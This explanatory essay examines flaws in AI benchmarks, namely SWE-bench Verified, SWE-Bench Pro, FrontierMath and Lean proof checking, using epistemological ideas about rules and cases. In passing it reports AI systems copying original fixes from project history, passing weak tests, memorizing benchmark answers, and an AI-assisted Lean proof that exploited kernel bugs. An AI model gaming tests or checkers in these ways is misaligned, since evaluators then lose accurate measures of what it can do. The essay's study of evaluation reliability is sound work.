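To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers and had three of them review each of 1,699 tasks. They rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or more on either scale. The review eliminated 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the final 500 from the rest. Its model GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of the new one. Scores also rose among tasks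 of similar difficulty, which suggests the review removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) were confident that only 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, citing the facts that maintainers had accepted every original fix and three reviewers had checked every task. They also examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and extrapolated from that sample.

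### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced details of the original fix that a correct patch did not need. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior that the issue never mentioned. The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous problems.

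One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what it does. In another task, the original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all of them, but the AI system is shown only one.

About 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4 percent) were flawed, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of trouble. But 16 percent may be too low, since the audit skipped the other 362 tasks. Tests that are too strict are probably rare among tasks that o3 solved reliably, but tests that are too weak may be common there because they make a task easier.

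Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for weak tests by comparing AI-written patches with the original fixes. In one task, a mathematics library gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with one option switched off. An AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever that option was off. The patch passed the tests, although the library would now accept points with imaginary coordinates that it should reject. The researchers estimate that weak tests raised the scores of the three tools they studied by about 6 percentage points.

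*SWE-ABS* (2026), which presents a method for strengthening the tests, treats passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch. The mathematics library shows that passing is not sufficient, but the pylint task shows that it is not always necessary.

### Fixes that models remember

The February audit also found contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the benchmark's problems or solutions. This was likely because the projects are public and popular, and OpenAI had warned of it in 2024. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the project may have added this parameter around version 4.1, which is correct.

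OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, with up to 15 attempts to draw out what they remembered. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

These examples prove that contamination occurred but not how much it mattered. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to several models piece by piece and had human experts look for details the models had not yet been told. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65 percent of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests on more than 18 percent.

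A model that remembers a fix might still be able to work it out, so Chen and colleagues disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what the programs did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The disguise did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, although the models needed more steps to solve them. Memory is therefore a more likely explanation for most of the drop than added difficulty.

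Contamination makes strict tests more misleading. A capable model whose training data did not include the pylint fix will probably fail that task, while a weaker model that has memorized the function name has a better chance.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second reversal

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent both problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They report that people wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where relevant, the names the tests would expect. The public tasks came from projects whose licenses, they argued, create legal barriers to using the code in commercial training data. Other tasks came from private code they had bought from startups.

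In February, OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix. It later audited Pro's tasks and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286.

Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the AI analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

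The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions ask for one space and the hidden test expects two. It also reports that the two reviews agreed in 74 percent of cases, but OpenAI says only that the engineers' and agents' judgments overlapped that often on the category of flaw. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

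The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been 70 percent. Each review's counts give a minimum for how many broken tasks the best model passed.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
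| Tasks passed at 80.3 percent | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main flaw was weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |

Weak tests explain some of these passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later revision of the benchmark, describes a task to add a cache, which stores data for reuse. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

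But even if the model passed every task with weak tests, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with a different main flaw by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have remembered the fix. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both added notes about memorization to the Pro scores they published with new models. Some systems had found the original fix in a project's history and copied it, so the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June.

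OpenAI had an interest in discrediting Pro. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding agent had scored 31 on Pro in Artificial Analysis's index and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check them. However, the revision by Dan and colleagues, whose team included one of Pro's lead creators, went further than OpenAI had, repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89. Many of the repairs only corrected the scripts that run the tests, but 141 of the repaired or discarded tasks had tests that required something the instructions did not state.

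### What overturned the tests

Whether a test counts as a rule or a case depends on the set of items being judged. A task's tests are a rule for judging all the patches that someone could write for it. When the items are the tasks in a benchmark, "this task is sound" is a verdict on a single case, and the reviewers in 2024 gave such verdicts. These resembled the particularist's known cases but were much less secure than Moore's belief about his finger. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. To know that a task is valid, a reviewer would have to know how its tests treat patches that nobody has written yet.

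People overturned the tests mostly by judging individual cases more closely. Anyone who sees a correct patch fail because of a function name can tell that the test is wrong, much as the hallucinated unicorn showed that Chisholm's principle was wrong. Such cases can be hard to find without a capable system to produce them. When Dan and colleagues examined failed attempts by strong AI agents, they flagged 39 tasks that they had missed when comparing the instructions with the tests and the original fix. Successful attempts would not have helped, since a passing patch gives no reason to suspect that the tests are too strict.

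The reviewers used general methods to decide where to look, and they needed those methods to detect contamination. A patch that a model remembers can be identical to one it worked out itself, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart from the patch alone. Chen and colleagues had to disguise the code to show that some passing scores depended on memory.

The engineers also relied on the principle that tests should not demand what the instructions leave out, but people apply this principle differently. Brand and Denain describe a task whose issue reports a problem with negative hours, while its tests also cover negative minutes. They were deliberately strict and counted the task as flawed, though a programmer could reasonably be expected to think of minutes too. Different standards may explain part of the gap between their estimate of 5 to 10 percent and OpenAI's 16 percent.

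### Whether expert review secures a starting case

About 82 flawed tasks had got past three reviewers, any one of whom could have removed them. The reviewers probably missed the flaws because they could see the tests, and it is easy to overlook a missing detail when you already know it. Adding reviewers helps less if they all tend to miss the same things. Dan and colleagues therefore gave each set of revised instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, and kept the revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This adds another good solution from an independent source, though it still does not show how the tests treat every other patch.

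Maintainers are the natural experts on their own projects, but their verdicts also vary. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. After adjusting for inconsistency in the reviews, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. It needed the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the original fixes in the sample, all of which their projects had once accepted. They rated most of the others as close to acceptable, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about finishing touches. "This patch solves the issue" is therefore probably a safer judgment to start from than "this patch is good enough to accept".

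The engineers of 2026 could be wrong too. Their greater number is a weak reason to prefer their verdicts, and a better one is that they could point to particular demands in the tests that the instructions had left out. The repairs provide a further check. Every system that tried the original version of one task had failed. Some had reported an application's name as "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues left the test alone and added the missing rule to the instructions, and all five systems they tried then solved the task. This fits the view that the systems had lacked information rather than skill, although extra instructions would also make a fair task easier. A benchmark's makers are free to change the question to suit the test, as this repair did, but Chisholm could not have rescued a bad criterion of knowledge by asking about something else.

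## FrontierMath's expert answers and their correction with AI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that each have a single correct answer. Such problems seem safer to mark than SWE-bench's coding tasks, because the reference answer is either right or wrong, while a SWE-bench test has to work on patches that nobody has written yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and with funding from OpenAI. In June 2026 it released a second version, which addressed errors that AI had helped to find in 42 percent of the problems.

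### How the problems are written and marked

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presents new, unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Other mathematicians review each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and difficulty. The answers are whole numbers or other exact objects, so a program can mark them. One sample problem asks for a prime number and another for a polynomial of degree 19. The problems are also meant to be "guessproof", with less than a 1 percent chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

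Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a model one point if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, but the reasoning earns no marks. A model with a flawless argument therefore still gets zero if its result differs from a mistaken reference answer.

The first version of FrontierMath had 350 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contained 50 at research level.

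### From one error in twenty to 42 percent

In 2024 Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time. About 1 problem in 20 had errors that needed correcting, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues compared to that of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labeled photographs. No model they tested solved more than 2 percent of the FrontierMath problems.

More faults emerged once models improved. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two from January 2026 that had affected scores. One was in the grading program for one problem. Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that five versions or settings of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other was in the wording of a problem. Epoch AI corrected the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4, and only two solved it.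 Epoch AI also found a misstated problem among its public samples. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but it said it would publish new scores only after people had thoroughly reviewed which ones were.

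In version 2, released on June 12, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1 to 3 and 7 from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42 percent. The third flagged by May comes to about 117 problems, so roughly 30 or more of the faulty ones were either flagged later by the AI-assisted review or found by people.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". All the scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4.

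The errors had made systems look much weaker than they were. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system set a record on the old Tier 4 by solving 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48 percent. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. Version 2 corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Two of the 50 were public, so 29 to 31 of the private ones were sound. If the system got no credit on faulty problems, it solved 74 to 79 percent of the sound ones.

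The second reviewers in 2024 had found few of these faults. If their sample was as faulty as the later set, they caught about one fault in eight. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI kept adding problems and may have counted small faults differently. Still, a second review can only measure the errors that reviewers notice. To check an answer independently, a reviewer would have to spend hours or days solving the problem. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but the reviewer can easily miss the same gap the author missed.

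Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still listed no corrections to version 2 in mid-November 2026. This is only weak evidence that it is sound, because most of the first version's faults also went unnoticed for long periods.

The 42 percent includes wrong reference answers, misstated problems and other faults, which Epoch AI's changelog does not separate. When a problem is misstated, the reference answer may be right for the question the author meant, while the model's answer is right for the question it received. The calculation below uses only the share of wrong reference answers, which it sets at 5 percent for illustration.

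### When a system and the reference answer disagree

Suppose a system and the reference answer give different numbers. Moore advised giving up whichever claim one is less sure of, and here we can calculate how sure to be. Let *e* be the share of reference answers that are wrong, and let *a* be the system's accuracy, the share of problems it actually gets right. Assume for now that the system's errors are independent of errors in the reference answers, and that two wrong answers never match. The second assumption is reasonable for guessproof problems, since two unrelated slips are very unlikely to produce the same twelve-digit number.

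Take 2,000 problems, with *e* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.90. The reference answer is wrong on 100 of them.

1. On 1,710 problems both are right, so they agree.
2. On 90 problems the system is right and the reference answer is wrong.
3. On 190 problems the reference answer is right and the system is wrong.
4. On 10 problems both are wrong, with different answers.

They disagree on 290 problems, and the system is right on 90 of those, or 31 percent. In general, the system is right and the reference answer wrong on a share *ea* of the problems. The two agree only when both are right, which happens on a share (1 − *e*)*a*, so they disagree on the remaining 1 − *a* + *ea*. The chance that the system is right in a disagreement is therefore

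*ea* / (1 − *a* + *ea*).

The table keeps *e* at 5 percent and varies the system's accuracy.

| System's true accuracy | Score against the answer key | System right when they disagree | Reference answer right | Neither right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% | 66% | 3% |
| 97% | 92.2% | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% | 16% | 1% |

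The first row resembles the situation in 2024. A model that solved 2 percent of the problems disagreed with nearly every reference answer, and only about one in a thousand of those disagreements would have exposed an error in the reference answer. When a system is right 97 percent of the time, most disagreements point to such an error. This helps explain why so many errors could go unnoticed until capable models arrived.

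Among disagreements, the system is right more often than the reference answer when *ea* is greater than (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* > 1 − *e*. The system therefore has to be more accurate than the key, which here means above 95 percent. To be right in more than half of all disagreements, it needs slightly more, 95.2 percent, because in some of them both are wrong.

The formula also explains what happened to the rankings. Under these assumptions, a system's score is its true accuracy multiplied by 1 − *e*, so a faulty key lowers every score in the same proportion and doesn't change their order. People could therefore use a bad key to get a decent idea of which model was best, but not of how good the models were.

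### One score, two explanations

To use the formula, an evaluator needs to know *a*. But evaluators normally estimate a system's accuracy by counting how often it matches the reference answers, and here the reliability of those answers is in question.

A system that scores 85.5 percent may be 90 percent accurate and marked against a key that is 95 percent accurate, as in the example above, or the two figures may be reversed. Either way, the system and the key disagree on 290 of 2,000 problems. The system is right in 90 of those disagreements in the first case and in 190 in the second. The score is the product of the two accuracies, so it is the same in both cases. Marking more answers against the same key will therefore not show which figure is the system's accuracy.

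This is the problem of the criterion in a very small form, since the evaluator could work out either accuracy only from the other.

Whether Fable 5 is more accurate than the corrected key depends on how many of the key's answers are still wrong, which has to be guessed. The model scored 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 of version 2. Since 0.933 times 0.933 is about 0.87, it would be more accurate than the key only if more than about 7 percent of the corrected answers were still wrong. Someone who trusts Epoch AI's human review will probably assume a lower error rate than that, but the score itself is not evidence for one.

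### Errors in common

The weakest assumption is that the system's errors are independent of errors in the reference answers. Both the mathematician and the system are more likely to get a difficult problem wrong, and both may overlook the same special case or rely on the same false claim in a textbook. The next table is for the system with 97 percent accuracy, which is wrong on 60 of the 2,000 problems, and assumes that 40 of those errors are on problems where the reference answer is also wrong.

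| | Independent errors | 40 shared problems, different wrong answers | 40 shared problems, same wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements | 157 | 120 | 80 |
| System right | 97 (62%) | 60 (50%) | 60 (75%) |
| Reference answer right | 57 (36%) | 20 (17%) | 20 (25%) |
| Wrong answers marked correct | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Score | 92.2% | 94% | 96% |

In every column, when the system and the reference answer disagree, the system is right more often than the reference answer. Overlap between their errors removes the same number of cases from both sides, so the threshold *a* > 1 − *e* stays the same. Overlap does change how strongly a disagreement suggests that the system is right, and whether it strengthens or weakens that evidence depends on whether the wrong answers match.

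The last column is the most troubling. The system does well on the disagreements and has a higher score, but an evaluator who examines only disagreements will never find the 40 wrong answers on which everyone agrees. Some of the agreements also need checking, preferably a random sample.

A system trained on the answer key would produce this kind of overlap, since it would learn the mistakes along with the correct answers. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and had access to their solutions, except for 50 that Besiroglu and colleagues say were chosen at random and withheld for testing. The corrections in version 2 also make it possible to check whether a model repeatedly gave the old key's wrong answers. If it did, coincidence would be a poor explanation, because the problems are guessproof. The model would have either made the same mistakes as the problem writers or seen their answers.

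Shared errors also make a second AI system less useful as a check. If two systems agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, and their errors are unrelated, they are almost certainly right. But models trained on similar mathematical literature may have the same gaps. The models that answered 281718171540 were right about the question they had been given, but their agreement alone could not have ruled out a shared misreading.

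### What settles a disagreement

An evaluator could accept the system's answer whenever it differs from the key. If errors are independent and the system is 97 percent accurate, this would reduce the key's wrong answers from 100 to 60 out of 2,000. But the system would then score 100 percent, because it would be graded against its own answers, just as Roxanne's gas gauge had a perfect record when she checked it against its own readings. This is a good reason to have people review the AI's flags, provided that they do more than approve them.

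Recomputing the answer is often the easiest independent check. If the disputed answer is the number of objects of some kind, a program may be able to list all of them for small cases and show which of two formulas is wrong. The method should differ from those used to produce either answer, since repeating a calculation tends to repeat its mistakes.

An expert can also solve the problem without seeing either answer. If the expert's result matches one of them, the match is very unlikely to come from an unrelated slip. This takes hours or days of a specialist's time for each problem, so it makes sense to do it mainly for disagreements. In the first example, that means 290 problems instead of 2,000. Settling them would also distinguish the two explanations of the score, because the evaluator would learn whether the system was right in 90 of the disagreements or in 190.

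A reader can look for a mistake in a written proof but can't locate one from the final number alone. Anyone who finds the bad step in the "proof" that 2 = 1 can reject it without knowing how often its author is right. Likewise, the 31 percent from the formula is a reasonable starting estimate only while nobody has examined the disagreement, and it no longer matters once a reader finds that the reference solution left out a case.

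First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, relies on such reading. In October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade five AI systems' anonymized solutions to ten problems. They found major errors in every solution one system submitted and judged that another had solved nine of the ten problems. To reach these verdicts, they had to trust their own ability to recognize a valid step, but they did not have to assume that either system was generally reliable. Trusting that ability assumes less than trusting an answer that took somebody days to find, although readers miss errors too.

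Reading a model's solution can also reveal that a correct answer is less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* includes comments from mathematicians on how OpenAI's models solved problems they had written. Ken Ono, a number theorist, was generally favorable about one solution but found its written explanation somewhat lacking in rigor. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, judged solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The marking program gave these solutions full credit, which was right if the only question was whether the answers were correct.

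Some problems need no reference answer, because an object with certain properties can be very hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate set of open problems in which a program called a verifier tests each proposed solution. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole proofs, with problems stated in the formal language of the proof checker Lean.

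## Machine-checked proofs as a certified method

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs so that a program can check every step. It is the strongest case for methodism in AI evaluation, because people can rely on the check even when a proof is too long for anyone to read.

### How Lean checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) calls a proof formal if all of it has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does this, because there are too many steps to check by hand. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and more than 700 people have since contributed to its library, Mathlib. New proofs can cite any of Mathlib's nearly 300,000 theorems.

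A proof goes through four stages:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The author of the proof, a person or an AI system, writes instructions such as "use induction" or "simplify both sides".
3. A part of Lean called the elaborator expands the instructions into a complete proof.
4. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks the complete proof against fixed rules and accepts or rejects it.

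The first three stages can go wrong without letting a bad proof through. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, stresses that the elaborator is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject bad input on its own. The kernel applies the same checks whether the author is a famous mathematician or an AI system trying to cheat.

Here is a small example, without its proof:

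```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_square (n : Nat) (h : IsEven n) : IsEven (n * n)
```

The first line defines a number *n* as even if there is some *k* for which *n* = 2*k*. (`Nat` stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.) The second line states that if *n* is even, so is its square. The proof takes the *k* for *n* and must supply a new one for *n* × *n*. Since 2*k* × 2*k* = 2 × (2*k* × *k*), the number 2*k* × *k* works. The kernel would reject a proof that supplied *k* × *k* instead.

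When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement as written follows from Lean's axioms, assuming the kernel works. Someone still has to decide whether the statement is the one people had in mind.

### Slips in the statement

Suppose the author had defined an even number *n* by the condition *n* − 2*k* = 0 for some natural number *k*. In ordinary arithmetic this is equivalent to *n* = 2*k*, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 7 − 14 is 0, and choosing *k* = 7 makes 7 even. Every number is even under this definition, so the theorem about squares is trivially true and the kernel will accept a proof of it. An evaluator could catch the mistake by testing the definition on a case whose answer is already known, such as whether Lean can prove that 7 is even.

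In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately applied the same quirk to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In his version, the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upward. Six kernels accepted the proof. When he checked 999,998 of those numbers with exact arithmetic, the two primes added up to the right total only for 6.

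Other slips make a statement false. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People are likely to find this kind of slip sooner, because nobody can prove the faulty statement. But if a benchmark gives credit for refuting a conjecture as well as for proving it, an AI system could earn that credit by setting all three numbers to zero. An unexpectedly easy proof or refutation is a good reason to reread the statement.

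Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the correct statement of the theorem takes only a couple, so someone who knows Lean can check the statement quickly. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. This theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification in October 2026. According to the Xena Project, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the ones that belong to no family.

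Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument is reasonable, although it sounds circular. If a faulty definition had put the wrong group on the list, a real simple group would be missing, and the statement would be false. The argument is particularist because it relies on the sporadic groups that mathematicians already know. It would not rule out a definition that was too broad, since a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

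A correct statement also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a faulty argument into Lean may replace it with a different argument that works. This is harmless if the evaluator wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters if the evaluator is grading the written proof.

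Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. A mathematician can still read a single definition of "even" and see what is wrong with it.

### The record in 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated both the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

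This is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks. All three withdrawals trace back to a single error, and 55 percent of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would have occurred in an unchecked manuscript more than half the time. The better reason to think Lean would have helped is that its kernel checks whether each step follows from the one before it, and a step with the wrong sign does not. A methodist would welcome this reason because it is based on how the procedure works rather than on its score.

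Lean code can also cover less than the manuscript it accompanies. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems in the release with code, and the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people had still not checked this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

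A much smaller audit did find mismatches. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's reexamination of 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. More kernels would not have found these mistakes, because kernels check the proofs in the files and not the text on the pages.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark uses Lean to mark attempts at 68 problems. Unlike FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 4, it does not rely on expert answers, which could be wrong, but an error in a problem's formal statement could also make the results wrong. AI formalized 18 of the 68 problems for the benchmark, so some of these statements are themselves AI output that people need to check.

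Evaluators can prevent an AI system from proving something easier than what they asked for by fixing the problem statement in advance. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes Comparator, a tool that checks a solution against a file written beforehand. In his example, the file leaves gaps for a number called `large` and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solver fills them with 38 and a short proof. Fixing the file does not correct any mistakes already in it.

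First Proof's second round relied on human referees instead. Referees can notice that a solution answers the wrong question, and they judge the argument the system submitted, not a translation of it. But they can miss errors, and someone who doubts their verdict has to find other specialists or read the proof. By contrast, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a check in Lean. For Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If a statement is short, it seems best for people to read it and for the kernel to check the proof.

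### Why people trust the kernel

People usually trust the kernel because it is small enough for experts to inspect. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. He prefers systems that assume a few basic principles and derive everything else from them, including complicated kinds of definition. A mistake in a derived construction, unlike one in the kernel, cannot produce a contradiction.

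He was writing about a failure in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel. Lean's kernel had skipped a check on certain complicated definitions. That version of nanoda made the check but skipped a different one, and the proof exploited both gaps. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

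Nobody could reject the disproof from its conclusion alone, since the conjecture is open and might be false. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. That left no doubt that there was an error, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. Gopinathan's step resembles Moore's reversal, because the certainty that `False` is not true outweighed the kernel's acceptance of the proof.

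Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specializing in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. These mistakes were found by a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about proofs that people were relying on, but they show that a second checker can help.

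Using several checkers helps more if they make different mistakes. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a more ambitious attempt to rule out programming mistakes. Anthropic's Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent, which means it will never accept a proof of `False`. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs con-leche.

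The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, which raises the same problem as Roxanne's gas gauge. If the official kernel accepts false statements, it might have accepted this one. But unlike Roxanne's procedure, this one can fail, because an attempt to prove a kernel correct gets stuck where the kernel has a mistake. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this kind of work had already exposed one bug, and de Moura thinks that finishing it would have exposed the one behind the Collatz disproof. An accidental bug would also have to make the kernel wrongly accept this particular proof. The check therefore protects well against accidental bugs, but less well against someone who knows of a bug and wants to exploit it.

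The consistency proof also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system able to express ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. Someone who already trusts set theory with those axioms therefore has little reason to worry about Lean's logic in particular.

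Lean's record on known theorems is weak evidence that its kernel rejects bad proofs. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) notes that Fermat's Last Theorem completed a well-known list of 100 theorems that people had set out to formalize. This shows that proof assistants can handle serious mathematics, but a broken kernel that accepted everything would also have accepted all 100. Testing whether a kernel is too lenient requires giving it bad proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of kernels, does this with a shared set of tests, some of which a kernel should accept and some of which it should reject.

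### Methodist about proofs, particularist about the kernel

Mathematicians who accept a 13-million-line proof because the kernel passed it are acting as methodists. They have not read the proof and never will, so they are not checking the kernel's result against their own judgment. They also have a better answer than Locke or Hume to the charge that their starting point is arbitrary. Many of the kernel's rules are like Chisholm's axioms, in that understanding them seems to be enough to see that they are true. One such rule is that if *A* implies *B*, and *A* is true, then *B* is true.

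That seems right for the simplest rules, but the history of the other rules looks more particularist. Around 1900 it seemed obvious that any condition defines a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Mathematicians gave up the principle because of this one case, and both modern set theory and the type theory behind Lean grew out of attempts to avoid the contradiction.

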